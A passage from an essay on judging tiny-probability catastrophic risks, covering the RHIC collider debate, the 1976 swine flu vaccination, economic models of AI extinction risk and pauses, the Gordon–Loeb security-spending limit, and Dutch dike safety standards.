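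Some of the physicists' reassurances were wrong. Dar's group wrote that it would be safe to run the collider for 500 million years, which is 50 million ten-year runs. If each run had a 2 in 100 million chance of destroying the Earth, the total chance would be 63%, the same as with the million companies. Busza's group first said that a bound of about 1 in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error", but withdrew the claim after Kent criticized it.

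Kent derived a stricter standard from the rule for radioactive waste. A 1-in-a-million chance each year of killing about five people amounts to 0.000005 expected deaths a year. A disaster that would kill 6 billion people gives the same expected deaths if its yearly probability is about 1 in 10^15. He argues that the acceptable level should be far lower still, because society should be more averse to one huge disaster than to many small ones, and because this figure leaves out future generations.

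One objection is that a standard this strict would stop valuable work, and not only in physics. Kent replies that further theoretical work and some cautious preliminary experiments could almost certainly have lowered the risk bounds for RHIC a great deal. He accepts that some experiments might have to wait or never happen. He would reconsider the standard if it proved impossible to apply consistently, but he wants to see specific examples first.

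He also considers an "asteroid test", under which an artificial extinction risk is acceptable if it is smaller than the natural risk from asteroids, about 1 in a billion a year. He is unconvinced, since an industry that killed 10,000 bystanders a year couldn't justify those deaths by pointing out that far more people die of natural causes.

Kent is right that the bounds weren't negligible, but his own standard, a yearly probability of 1 in 10^15, is much stricter than the expected-loss rule. At $12 million per death, 6 billion deaths would be a loss of $72 quadrillion, so his standard limits the expected loss to $72 a year. Almost any experiment is worth more than that. If the collider's results were worth $100 million a year more than it cost, the rule would allow a yearly probability of up to 1.4 in a billion. The main bound from Dar's group was 2 in a billion a year, slightly above that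 limit, so it wouldn't be sufficient without the theoretical arguments. Kent concedes that his standard might be too strict once the benefits are weighed, but he insists that the risk would then be worth taking, not negligible.

He adds that the collider might also lead to a discovery that saves a great many lives, and that the chance of this could easily be more than 1 in 10^15. People can imagine unlikely benefits as readily as unlikely disasters. When both are that improbable, nobody can say confidently which is larger, so a reckless decision-maker might not know whether to build the collider or ban it.

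### Which safety decisions depend on the answer?

Most safety decisions don't involve probabilities this tiny. The plant's lowest estimate of the chance of an accident, 0.2% a year, is 2,000 times higher than a threshold of one in a million, so none of the proposed ways to avoid fanaticism would give the managers a reason to ignore the accident. *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* makes the same point about risks as low as one in a million, which people routinely pay to prevent or insure against.

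Seat belts are a common example, because the chance of a fatal crash on any single trip is tiny. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* objects that people wear them to reduce the overall risk from a lifetime of trips, which is much larger. Wearing one is therefore reasonable, but that doesn't show that people should make arbitrarily large sacrifices for a one-in-a-million chance of something enormous.

The period matters for larger hazards too. In the forecasting tournament, the superforecasters' median probability that AI would cause human extinction was one in a million by 2030 and 0.38% by 2100. An official with a threshold slightly above one in a million could ignore the first figure but not the second, although both are the same group's estimates for the same hazard. The longer period is better to use if preventing the harm has to start well before 2030.

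A hazard can also be fairly likely while each contribution to preventing it makes only a tiny difference. Suppose a $10 billion programme would halve a 1% chance of a catastrophe, and each of its 10,000 grants of $1 million contributes equally. Each grant then lowers the probability by 1 in 2 million. An official who rejected every grant that lowered the probability by less than one in a million would reject all of them, even though together they would lower it by half a percentage point. The official should assess the whole programme first and then ask which grants belong in it.

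The dispute does matter for experiments like RHIC, where bounds on the risk from ten years of running ranged from 1 in 100,000 to 2 in 100 billion, and for proposals whose case depends on harm to far more people than are now alive. Analysts can identify such proposals by limiting the loss to people alive today and recalculating the break-even probability. If the measure is still worth its cost at a probability the evidence supports, a reckless official and a cautious one can both approve it. If it is worth its cost only with a larger loss or a probability nobody can check, officials have to choose between the rules.

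## What if the measure has risks of its own, or the decision could wait?

In the calculations so far, the plant's protective system could waste money but couldn't hurt anyone. Suppose it works by flooding the reactor with a chemical that stops the reaction, and that a false alarm could trigger it at the wrong moment and cause an accident. If q is the yearly chance of such a failure and M is the harm it would do, the system's net benefit is

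r × p × L − C − q × M,

and the break-even probability becomes

p* = (C + q × M) / (r × L).

If a false alarm has a 1% chance each year of causing the full $2 billion accident, it adds an expected loss of $20 million a year, as much as the system costs. This doubles the break-even probability from 2% to 4%. At the experts' average estimate of 3.7%, an expected gain of $17 million a year becomes an expected loss of almost $3 million. At the 10% estimate, the system stops being worth its cost only if the yearly chance of a false alarm causing the accident is above 4%.

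At the average estimate, the system would still make the plant safer, because it removes 1.9 percentage points of risk and adds 1. Viscusi calls this kind of comparison, which looks only at a policy's net effect on safety, risk-risk analysis. If q were above 1.9%, the system would make the plant more dangerous and would not be worth installing even if it were free.

Analysts can easily get q wrong, because they may have studied the original hazard for years, while nobody has yet run the new system at full scale. If they use a cautious, high estimate for p but a central estimate for q, or leave q out, they bias the comparison towards the measure.

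### The precautionary principle

The precautionary principle, versions of which appear in environmental treaties and European law, holds that regulators should act against a serious threat even when the evidence for it is incomplete. Sunstein objects in his 2005 book *Laws of Fear* that strong versions of the principle forbid every option. At the plant, they would forbid running without the system, because there could be an accident, and forbid installing it, because a false alarm could cause one. They would also forbid closing the plant, because that might leave a water company without the chlorine it needs.

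In Sunstein's examples, if a regulator keeps a new drug off the market to avoid side effects, patients the drug would have saved may die, and if a country gives up nuclear power, it may burn more coal. He thinks the precautionary principle seems helpful only because people notice some risks and overlook others. They tend to notice vivid or new risks and to trust whatever seems natural.

The philosopher Daniel Steel replied in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015) that a precaution has to be proportionate, which he says requires consistency and efficiency. Consistency means that the version of the principle that justifies a precaution must not also forbid it. Efficiency means that regulators should prefer the consistent precaution that costs least.

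Suppose the plant's managers decide to guard against any $2 billion accident with a yearly probability above 0.5%. The original hazard qualifies at the average estimate. If the false alarm has a probability of 1%, it qualifies too, so the managers must reject the system under the same rule and look for another. If the false alarm has a probability of 0.1%, they can install the system.

Steel's version is coherent, which answers Sunstein's main objection, but its verdict depends heavily on the cutoff. If the chance of a false alarm is just above 0.5%, the system is ruled out, whereas a chance just below 0.5% is ignored. The expected-loss rule would treat the two cases almost identically. The principle is therefore most useful when regulators can judge which threats are credible but can't put numbers on them.

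### The 1976 swine flu vaccination

In early 1976 a new influenza virus infected about 230 soldiers at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, and killed one. It seemed to be related to the virus behind the 1918 pandemic, which had killed more than half a million Americans. In March President Gerald Ford announced a plan to vaccinate the whole country, and Congress provided $135 million.

Vaccination began in October and had reached about 45 million people when the government suspended it in December. The feared pandemic never came, but the vaccine had apparently caused about one extra case of Guillain-Barré syndrome for every 100,000 people vaccinated, or roughly 450 cases. The syndrome causes paralysis, and most patients recover, but about 5% died, which implies roughly 20 to 25 deaths from the vaccine.

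The outcome was bad, but the original decision may still have been reasonable. If all 218 million Americans had received the vaccine, the same rates would have meant about 2,200 cases and 110 deaths. At $12 million per death and an assumed $1 million per non-fatal case, the loss would have been about $3.4 billion. The programme's budget adds about $0.8 billion in today's money. A pandemic like the one in 1957 might have killed 70,000 Americans, and preventing half of those deaths would have been worth $420 billion. The programme would therefore have broken even if the probability of such a pandemic was about 1%.

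Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg, who reviewed the episode for the government in 1978, reported that experts' private estimates of the chance of a pandemic had ranged from about 2% to 20%. At those odds, the programme was worth its cost even with the side effect included. Officials couldn't have considered the side effect in March, because nobody expected it.

By October the case was weaker because the southern hemisphere's winter had passed without an outbreak, making a pandemic less likely than it had seemed in March. Neustadt and Fineberg criticized officials for deciding to use the vaccine at the same time as they decided to make it. The virologist Albert Sabin had proposed storing it until the virus reappeared. That would have avoided nearly all the harm from the vaccine, but distributing it after a pandemic had begun would have taken weeks or months, so the vaccine would have prevented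 fewer deaths.

### Forgone benefits and the AI dilemma

A measure's cost includes any good it prevents. Suppose closing the plant would remove the hazard entirely, but its products are worth $150 million a year more than they cost to make. At the estimated 10% probability, closing it would prevent $200 million of harm and give up $150 million, for a net benefit of $50 million. The protective system without false alarms is better, with a net benefit of $80 million. Closing the plant is the better choice only if the probability is above 13%.

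For a technology that could greatly raise living standards, most of the cost of a ban would be forgone benefits. The Stanford economist Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks how much risk of human extinction people should accept in return for faster growth from AI. In his first model, running the AI raises consumption by g a year and has a yearly probability δ (delta) of killing everyone. People should keep running it until

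v(c) = g / δ,

where v(c) is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. For the United States, Jones puts a year of life at about $250,000 and a year's consumption at about $40,000, so v is about 6 today. It rises as people get richer, because extra goods matter less to them and staying alive matters more.

Jones assumes that g is 10%. If δ is 1%, people should run the AI until v reaches 10. How long that takes depends on η, the coefficient of relative risk aversion from Weitzman's theorem, which determines how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If η is 1, they should stop after 40 years, when consumption is 55 times higher and they have taken a one in three risk of extinction. If η is 2, they should stop after 4.5 years, when consumption is 57% higher and they have taken a 4% risk. If δ is 2%, they should never start, with either value of η. Jones says he made up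 both values of δ.

His second model avoids that guess by calculating the largest one-time extinction risk worth accepting in return for adopting AI permanently. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year.

| η | AI raises growth to 10% | AI also halves mortality | AI makes consumption infinite | AI also halves mortality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
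| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 27% | 2.6% | 27% |

Well-being has an upper limit when η is 2 or more, so even infinite consumption adds little to it. With η equal to 2 and Jones's other numbers, infinite consumption would make a year of life only a sixth better than it is now. People would have to risk all their remaining years for that improvement.

Lower mortality gives people more years, which don't lose value in the same way. With Jones's 1% discount rate and 1% mortality, the value of future years shrinks by 2% a year. Halving mortality reduces that rate to 1.5%, which makes the future a third more valuable. A 25% chance of losing everything would cancel that gain, so the limits in the mortality columns are just above 25% when η is 2 or 3.

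The median AI expert in the forecasting tournament put the risk of extinction at 3%. If AI only speeds up growth, that risk is below Jones's limit when η is 2 and above it when η is 3. If AI also halves mortality, both the experts' 3% and the superforecasters' 0.38% are far below the limit. Whether AI delivers the promised medical progress therefore matters more here than the disagreement between the two groups.

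That conclusion relies on treating a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, since each person has the same chance of dying either way. Jones notes that many people disagree, and that their view would lead to lower limits. The result also depends on how the model counts future people. With almost no discounting, η equal to 2 and infinite consumption, the limit falls to 3.1% without the medical gains but rises to 91% with them. The 91% limit is partly due to Jones keeping the birth rate constant, so that longer lives make the population grow faster forever. In another of his examples, where the number of births is fixed, doubling life expectancy would justify a risk of up to 50%.

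The second model also offers only two choices, adopting AI now or never. *‘The AI Dilemma’: An Extension for EAs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, adds a six-month pause that lowers the yearly risk of extinction from 1% to 0.95% or 0.9%. With AI-driven growth of 30% a year, the pause usually reduces welfare slightly because it delays the gains. It increases welfare only when extra consumption keeps much of its value, and then only if the pause achieves the larger reduction or people discount the future very little. The post also calculated the best length for a pause, but its author reported in 2025 that the code contained an error and that correcting it makes pausing the best choice in more cases.

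### When standing still is dangerous

Jones's first model treats stopping as perfectly safe. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, consider a world that already has dangerous technologies, such as nuclear weapons. If the yearly hazard δ depends only on the level of technology A, the total hazard over all time is

X = ∫ δ(A) / (speed of progress at A) dA,

and the chance of surviving forever is e^(−X). Moving through a dangerous level twice as fast halves the time spent there and therefore halves its contribution to X. Suppose civilization has to pass through a stage with a 0.1% yearly risk. If that takes 100 years, the chance of catastrophe is about 9.5%. If it takes 50 years, the chance is about 4.9%. If civilization stops at that stage permanently, catastrophe is certain eventually.

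Wealth may strengthen this effect. As people get richer, spending a larger share of their income on safety becomes less of a sacrifice, so risk may rise at first and then fall. Faster growth would make the safer period start sooner.

The argument needs several conditions:

- The hazard has to fall fast enough for X to be finite. If catastrophe is certain in the long run anyway, a temporary acceleration doesn't change that.
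- Safety policy has to keep up with technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which policy improves on a fixed timetable and the hazard is A × (1 + t)^(−2) at time t. If A grows as the square root of 1 + t, X is 2 and the chance of survival is about 14%. If A grows as (1 + t)^1.5, X is infinite and nobody survives.
- Progress has to speed up across the board. Trammell and Aschenbrenner state their 2024 result for a "sector-neutral" acceleration, so it doesn't cover one that speeds up weapons and leaves vaccines behind.
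- The danger has to come mainly from possessing a technology, which they call state risk. If it comes from developing new technology, which they call transition risk, moving faster may not help.

For transition risk, they let the hazard rise with the speed of progress raised to a power ζ (zeta). If ζ is 1, ten experiments that each have a 1% chance of disaster are equally dangerous in one year or in ten. If ζ is 2, doubling the speed doubles the risk of covering the same ground. In that case, each step of progress at speed s adds a total hazard of

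a/s + b × s,

where a measures the state risk and b the transition risk. The safest speed is √(a/b). It is above zero whenever there is any state risk, but it can be much slower than the current speed. According to the December 2025 abstract by Trammell and Aschenbrenner, the safest growth rate is typically positive and may easily be high.

Whether this supports faster AI development depends on which kind of risk AI mostly creates and what people do with extra time. The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models both kinds of risk together with safety research. A pause in his model adds months of risk from the systems already running, but it also gives researchers time to make later systems safer. It reduces the total risk when

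m × A > w.

Here m is the fraction of the hazard that safety research removes each month, A is now the total hazard still to come, and w is the monthly hazard of running the current system. Gan bases his example on the AI Futures Project's scenario, in which full-speed development has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe. That corresponds to a total hazard of about 1.39, and the usual research effort removes about 8% of the hazard a month. A pause at the start therefore reduces the total risk if running the current system adds less than about 0.12 to the hazard each month, but every pause adds risk if research achieves nothing.

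In Gan's example, a lab can spend the first year only on safety research and then develop its systems on the original schedule. If research is just productive enough for this plan to meet his limits on risk and delay, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 8%, and customers lose 13% of the value of five years of services. These figures depend on research productivity, m, which nobody has measured. The 75% is also a judgement, and it is far higher than most participants in the tournament would have given.

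### What would it be worth to know first?

Waiting can also give decision-makers better estimates. Suppose again that the protective system has no false alarms and that the managers give each expert equal weight.

| True yearly probability | Expected yearly cost if the managers buy now | Expected yearly cost if they learn the probability first |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | $22 million | $4 million |
| 1% | $30 million | $20 million |
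| 10% | $120 million | $120 million |
| Average | $57.3 million | $48 million |

Each figure includes the cost of the system, if the managers buy it, and the expected loss from accidents. The averages differ by $9.3 million a year. This difference is the value of perfect information, the most the managers should pay for a study that reveals the true probability.

Information has value in this calculation only if it could change the decision. A study that showed only whether the third expert is right would be worth the full $9.3 million to the managers, because they would reject the system on either of the other two estimates. A better estimate of the value of a statistical life would be worth nothing, because no value in the federal range would change their decision.

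The managers could also wait to see whether accidents happen, but they would learn very little. After ten years without one, the weight on the 10% estimate would fall from 33% to 16% and the average from 3.7% to 2.05%. The system would still be worth buying, though only just, and the plant would have gone a decade without protection.

### Two irreversibilities

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed that the prospect of learning more is a reason to avoid a step that can't be undone. Their example was building on a natural area. Suppose a dam is equally likely to gain $60 million or lose $40 million, so it is worth $10 million on average. If people can find out which by waiting a year, they can build only in the good case, which raises the average value to $30 million before any cost of delay. The extra $20 million is called the option value of waiting, and it exists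 even for people who aren't averse to risk.

People often use this argument in favour of precaution, since extinct species and dead people can't be brought back. But money spent on a safety measure may also be impossible to recover, which is a reason to delay it. Robert Pindyck has pointed out that climate policy involves both problems, since neither emitted carbon dioxide nor the money spent on a power station to replace coal can easily be recovered.

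Suppose the plant's managers are planning for ten years and ignoring discounting, and a study will reveal the true probability after one year. They can pay $200 million now for a system that lasts all ten years, or wait and pay $20 million for each year that remains. They might also be able to rent a system for $20 million a year and return it at any time.

| Plan | Expected ten-year cost |
|---|---|
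| Buy now without the option to return the system | $573 million |
| Wait for the study, then buy only if the hazard is 10% | $507 million |
| Rent now and return the system if the hazard is lower | $489 million |

If the purchase is final, waiting for the study saves $67 million, although the plant is unprotected for the first year. If the managers can return the system, they should install it at once and run the study while it protects the plant. If the study took more than three and a half years, even a final purchase would be better than waiting, because the unprotected years would cost more than the study saved.

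Neither kind of irreversibility therefore always outweighs the other. Managers should compare the harm they might suffer while waiting with the money they might waste by acting early, and look for a measure that they can cancel. In 1976, the government could have stopped after making the vaccine and lost only the cost of production, but it could not reverse the injections.

### Adopting a risky technology while learning about it

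Recent economic models apply these ideas to technologies such as AI, and their conclusions depend on how people learn about the danger. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman assume that society learns about the danger as time passes, whether or not it uses the technology. They conclude that adoption should start slowly and speed up if no disaster occurs. When the possible damage is proportional to the technology's productivity, a more promising technology may need to be adopted more slowly, because there is more to lose.

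Joshua Gans (2025) assumes instead that people discover the harms only by using the technology. They then learn nothing by waiting, so faster adoption is often better, especially if they can withdraw the technology when problems appear. Each assumption can be true of some dangers. Regulators could discover from limited use that a chatbot gives bad medical advice, but learning about an irreversible disaster by experiencing it would not help them.

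A regulator may also know less than the firm. In *Robust Technology Regulation*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024) look for rules that work well however the firm learns. They warn about technologies whose harms are rare and extreme. Each year without an accident makes the firm a little more confident, and it may continue when the regulator, with the same information, would stop. For example, the plant's ten years without an accident would encourage owners who pay only for property damage to go without the safety system long before it stopped being worthwhile for everyone. An ordinary tax on development can fail badly in such cases. Koh and Sanguanmoo favour a hard limit, with no extra tax as the firm develops further within it, so that the firm still responds to bad news.

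*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) allows for learning both from use and from the passage of time, and recommends an adaptive speed limit. The regulator works out how fast it would expand the technology if it were in charge and had only its own information, then makes that the maximum. For example, if it would allow ten plants to use a new process this year and twenty next year if there were no accidents, the limit is ten this year and rises to twenty only if there are no accidents. The firm may always choose fewer.

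They prove that, whatever the firm learns privately, society does at least as well on average under this policy as it would if the regulator made every decision itself. No policy can guarantee more, because the firm might know nothing that the regulator doesn't.

The proof relies on the firm being more willing to take risks than society is, either because it ignores some of the harm or because it gets an unusually large share of the gains. If such a firm builds only six plants, it must have seen something worrying or expect to learn something worth waiting for, and a more cautious regulator would want it to hold back too. When the technology can expand only in fixed steps, this is also the only policy that both has the guarantee and would never give the regulator reason to abandon it later.

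The guarantee is only as good as the regulator's own plan. A regulator that badly underestimates the danger will set the limit too high, and the firm may have no private information that would make it slow down. The model also assumes that the regulator can measure how far the technology has expanded and enforce the limit. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limit should be and who should decide.

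## How large should a safety budget be?

The plant's managers can use the break-even probability to decide whether to buy one protective system. But they can also spend almost any amount on inspections, sensors, training and spare pumps, so they need to know when to stop. If they buy the most effective measures first, each extra dollar prevents less harm than the one before. They should keep spending as long as the next dollar would prevent more than a dollar of expected loss.

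### An exponential model of spending

To find that point, the managers need to know how quickly the returns fall. Suppose that spending x a year leaves an expected loss of

E × e^(−x/a).

E is the expected loss if they spend nothing, and a is the amount that removes about 63% of the loss. Spending a second time removes 63% of what is left, and so on. Jones uses a formula of this kind for spending against AI risk. The managers want to make the total of spending and remaining loss,

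x + E × e^(−x/a),

as small as possible. One more dollar adds a dollar to the first term and takes (E/a) × e^(−x/a) dollars off the second. The two are equal when

x* = a × ln(E/a).

If E is below a, even the first dollar prevents less than a dollar of loss, so the best budget is zero. Otherwise, the best budget leaves an expected loss of a, however large the initial hazard.

If a is $10 million, spending $6.9 million halves the expected loss. These measures are cheaper than the protective system, which achieves the same reduction for $20 million.

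| Expected loss with no spending | Best budget | Budget as a share of expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| $4 million | zero | 0% |
| $20 million | $6.9 million | 35% |
| $200 million | $30 million | 15% |
| $2 billion | $53 million | 2.6% |

The first three rows correspond to the experts' estimates of 0.2%, 1% and 10% for the $2 billion accident. The last row could represent a 10% chance of a $20 billion accident. When E grows a hundredfold, from $20 million to $2 billion, the best budget grows less than eightfold, because every tenfold increase in E adds $23 million to the budget.

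The budget also depends on *a*, and more expensive protection can justify either a larger budget or none. If the only measures available were as expensive as the protective system, *a* would be about $29 million. The best budget would then fall to zero for the $20 million hazard but rise to $56 million for the $200 million one.

### What a wrong estimate costs

Suppose the managers budget for an expected loss of $20 million when it is really $200 million. They spend $6.9 million, which leaves $100 million of expected loss, for a total of $107 million. With the right budget the total would have been $40 million, so the mistake costs them $67 million a year. If they instead budget for $200 million when the expected loss is really $20 million, they spend $30 million and leave $1 million of expected loss. The total is $31 million instead of $17 million, so this mistake costs them $14 million.

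If R is the true expected loss divided by the assumed expected loss, the cost of the error is a × (R − 1 − ln R), provided both losses are above a.

| Size of the error | Cost if they assumed too small a hazard | Cost if they assumed too large a hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Factor of 2 | $3.1 million | $1.9 million |
| Factor of 10 | $67 million | $14 million |
| Factor of 100 | $944 million | $36 million |

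A twofold error makes little difference in either direction. The two columns diverge for large errors because the harm left by too small a budget grows in proportion to the error, while the money wasted by too large a budget grows only with the logarithm of the error.

If the managers think expected losses of $20 million and $200 million are equally likely, the average is $110 million and the best budget is $24 million. The best budgets for the two estimates separately, $6.9 million and $30 million, average only $18.4 million, which would be right for an expected loss of $63 million, the geometric mean of the two estimates. A committee will therefore spend too little if each member proposes the best budget for their own estimate and the committee averages the proposals. Here this costs about $1.9 million a year. The committee should average the expected losses first and then set the budget.

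Managers who can't defend any weights could use minimax regret. It gives a budget of $20.6 million, with a largest regret of $6.2 million.

### The Gordon–Loeb limit

In 2002 Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb, of the University of Maryland, asked how much a firm should spend on protecting its information. They found that the answer is never more than 1/e, or about 37%, of the expected loss. The exponential model gives the same limit. The best budget as a share of the expected loss is

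x*/E = (a/E) × ln(E/a).

If k stands for a/E, this is k × ln(1/k), which reaches its maximum of 1/e (about 0.37) when k is 1/e. So for the $20 million hazard, no value of a justifies a budget above $7.4 million.

Gordon and Loeb's own model has more parts, which Callegaro, Fontana and colleagues (2025), in *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks*, set out. An attack occurs with probability p, succeeds with probability v and then costs ℓ, so the expected loss is v × p × ℓ. Spending z lowers the probability of success, at a diminishing rate. Gordon and Loeb proved their limit for two formulas for that probability:

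v / (αz + 1)^b and v^(αz + 1).

The constants α and b describe how well the spending works. The second formula is the exponential model with a = 1 / (α × ln(1/v)).

Suppose p × ℓ is $100 million and the first $10 million of spending squares v. If v is 0.5, that spending cuts the firm's expected loss from $50 million to $25 million, and the best budget is $18 million. If v is 0.9, it cuts the expected loss only from $90 million to $81 million. If v is 0.01, the expected loss is only $1 million to begin with. In both the second and third cases the firm should spend nothing extra, so the most exposed system is not always the best place to spend money. *Coordination in Network Security Games* (2012) describes the same pattern, in which the best investment is zero at both low and high vulnerability.

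The 37% limit holds for many other formulas. *Measuring the performance of investments in information security startups* (2024) credits the mathematician Yuliy Baryshnikov with a general proof in 2012. One sufficient condition is that each extra dollar removes no larger a percentage of the remaining loss than the dollar before it. At the best budget, the last dollar removes one dollar, which is a fraction 1/E* of the remaining loss E*. Every earlier dollar removed at least that fraction, so

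ln(E/E*) ≥ x*/E*, and therefore x* ≤ E* × ln(E/E*).

The right-hand side can't exceed E/e, whatever E* is.

Diminishing returns in dollars are not enough to guarantee this. Suppose each dollar prevents about $1.10 of loss until almost none is left. A firm with an expected loss of $20 million should spend about $18 million, or 91% of the expected loss. In 2006, the computer scientist Jan Willemson published a counterexample in which the best investment is 50% of the expected loss, and others, under slightly looser conditions, in which it is close to 100%.

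The limit also doesn't hold for measures that must be bought whole. At a hazard just above 2%, the plant's expected loss is just over $40 million, and the $20 million protective system is worth buying although it costs almost half the expected loss. For a sea wall that is useless until it is finished, it could be worth spending nearly the whole expected loss.

Another exception arises when an attacker reacts to the defences. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) models both sides as rational and finds that a defender may do best to spend as much as the entire potential loss. The Gordon–Loeb budget is too small over a wide range of vulnerabilities. A firm should therefore not treat 37% as a ceiling when it faces thieves, though it usually can for corrosion or human error.

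Callegaro and colleagues model security spending on the assumptions that each attack temporarily raises the chance of more attacks, as happens when criminals discover a new software flaw, and that defences become obsolete. The best policy under these assumptions adjusts spending as the threat changes, and it performs significantly better than a fixed budget in their simulations.

### Whose expected loss?

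The limit also depends on whose losses the firm counts. Gordon and his colleagues showed in 2015 that including harm to outsiders raises the best budget by at most 37% of that harm. At a 10% hazard, the plant's owners would count only the $200 million of property damage, expect to lose $20 million, and budget $6.9 million. Counting the deaths raises the expected loss to $200 million and the budget to $30 million. The owners' smaller budget costs them and outsiders a combined $67 million more a year than the larger one would.

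Liability for the deaths would narrow the gap. Under the Hand rule in American negligence law, a firm is at fault if it left out a precaution that would have cost less than the probability of the harm times its size. Applying this test to each precaution in turn comes close to the marginal rule. But *Safety-Critical Protective Systems and Margins of Safety* (Wortman, Kee and Kannan, 2020) points out that a profit-maximizing firm has no reason to protect others beyond the point where doing so raises its profit. US law also caps what nuclear operators owe after an accident, at $560 million until 1982 and about $7 billion after a 1988 amendment. Regulators therefore have to require the safety spending that owners would leave out.

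### Van Dantzig's dikes

The best-known use of the marginal rule is the mathematician David van Dantzig's calculation of how high a Dutch dike should be. He served on the Delta Committee, which the government appointed after the sea broke through dikes in the south-west of the Netherlands in February 1953. The flood killed about 1,800 people and destroyed property worth roughly 10% of the country's yearly output. Before the flood, engineers had mostly strengthened dikes from experience, without a target level of safety. TU Delft's *Optimization Example* reproduces van Dantzig's 1956 model with the committee's figures for South Holland.

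The chance that the sea rises above a height h in a given year is

P = e^(−(h − A)/B),

where A is 1.96 metres and B is 0.33 metres. Every 76 centimetres of extra height therefore makes a flood ten times less likely. Van Dantzig assumed that a flood would destroy everything behind the dike, a loss D of 24.2 billion guilders, and that the same risk would recur every year forever. With a reduced interest rate r of 1.5%, the total cost is

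I₀ + I × (h − h₀) + P × D / r.

I₀ is a fixed cost of 110 million guilders, I is the cost of each extra metre, 40.1 million guilders, and h₀ is the existing height of 3.25 metres. The total is smallest when one more centimetre costs as much as the flooding it prevents, which gives

P* = I × B × r / D.

With these figures, P* is about 1 in 125,000 a year, and the dike should be 5.83 metres high.

This is the exponential model with *a* = *I* × *B* = 13 million guilders. The old dike had a 2% chance of flooding each year, so the expected future loss was about 32 billion guilders. Raising the dike would cost 213 million and leave an expected loss of 13 million. A large error in the damage estimate would have changed the height only modestly. Ten times the damage would have justified another 76 centimetres, at a cost of about 30 million guilders.

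The government chose a standard of 1 in 10,000 instead. In van Dantzig's model, that choice saves about 33 million guilders in construction but adds almost 150 million in expected losses. The comparison is slightly unfair because the standard set the water level a dike had to withstand, and engineers expected dikes to survive somewhat higher water.

Van Dantzig considered only water flowing over the top of a dike, but dikes can also fail when water seeps underneath and washes out the sand. TU Delft reports that river dikes designed for a water level with a 1 in 1,250 chance of occurring each year often have around a 1 in 100 chance of failing each year. Calculating the best dike height to the centimetre was of little use if the model left out the most likely way for the dike to fail.

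The model also assumed that the country would make the decision only once. Eijgenraam and Morks (2006), of the Dutch economic policy bureau, call van Dantzig's solution "both incomplete and wrong" for a growing economy. As the land behind a dike becomes more valuable, the same probability of flooding means a larger expected loss. The country should therefore keep the expected yearly loss within a fixed range, which requires the probability of flooding to fall over time.

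Raising a dike a little every year is wasteful because each reinforcement has a fixed cost. The best plan is to wait until the flood probability reaches an upper limit, raise the dike a lot, and then let the probability increase again as the sea rises and the ground sinks. In most areas, each reinforcement should make a flood about ten times less likely.

### How the Dutch set their current standards

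In 2008 a second Delta Committee recommended making every flood standard at least ten times stricter, because population and wealth had grown so much since the 1960s. The committee did not compare the costs with the benefits. The government then commissioned a cost-benefit analysis, which *Economically efficient flood protection standards for the Netherlands* (Kind, 2014) describes.

The analysts simulated more than 600 floods. They used household surveys to value each death at about €7 million, each serious injury at €100,000 and each person's evacuation at €2,500. These and other intangible harms made up about 30% of the damage. The results included the following standards for 2050.

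| Area | Damage from a flood in 2050 | Cost of making a flood ten times less likely | Damage divided by cost | Efficient yearly flood probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near Rotterdam | €75.1 billion | €348 million | 216 | 1 in 13,700 |
| Betuwe, between the rivers | €70.8 billion | €850 million | 83 | 1 in 2,700 |
| Zutphen | €6.6 billion | €35 million | 189 | 1 in 8,700 |

A flood in Zutphen would do less than a tenth of the damage of one in the Betuwe, but Zutphen should have much better protection because the Betuwe's very long dikes make it much more expensive to protect. Kind found that, across all the areas, multiplying the ratio of damage to cost by 38 gives a good estimate of the efficient standard, so a ratio of 100 implies a standard of about 1 in 3,800. Van Dantzig's formula gives a similar multiplier, ln(10) divided by the interest rate, which is 42 at the 5.5% rate the government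 prescribed.

Kind concluded that standards along the Rhine and the Meuse were too low, while many on the coast were relatively high. To test this, the analysts drew 10,000 random combinations of the uncertain inputs. The 80% range for a typical standard spanned a factor of five, for example from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 5,000, but the ranking of the areas hardly changed. The exponential model suggests that such a wide range is tolerable because a standard in the middle of it is wrong by little more than a factor of two at either end, and an error of that size adds little cost.

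The committee's plan to raise flood protection standards tenfold would have cost an estimated €11.5 billion. Eijgenraam, Kind and colleagues (2014) found in *Economically Efficient Standards to Protect the Netherlands Against Flooding* that higher standards were efficient in only three regions. They report that the responsible minister's deputy accepted the results in 2012 as a basis for legislation, saving about €7.8 billion compared with the committee's plan.

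The Dutch flood standards in force since January 2017 are based on individual safety as well as economic efficiency. They start from a base level of protection for everyone behind a main flood defence, as the Delta Programme's *Delta decision* describes. Nobody's yearly risk of dying in a flood may exceed 1 in 100,000, according to the Delta Programme's *New flood risk management standards bill passed by House of Representatives* (2016). Protection is stricter where a flood could kill many people, do great economic damage or disable vital infrastructure. The law covers more than 200 stretches of dike, with standards from 1 in 300 to 1 in 1,000,000, as the trade site Dutch Water Sector reports. The standards now limit the probability that a dike fails, so they also cover failure caused by seepage.

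The base level is a deliberate exception to the marginal rule. Where few people live behind an expensive dike, the rule could leave each of them in much greater danger than people in a city.

### Why a cautious person may spend less

Kind also added a premium of 8% to the value of material damage to account for people's dislike of large losses. He assumed that a flood would cost a household half its consumption and that the government would compensate 75% of the loss. If compensation covered only half the loss, the premium would be 41%. With no compensation, the same formula gives about 370%. In this case, greater aversion to risk means more spending on dikes.

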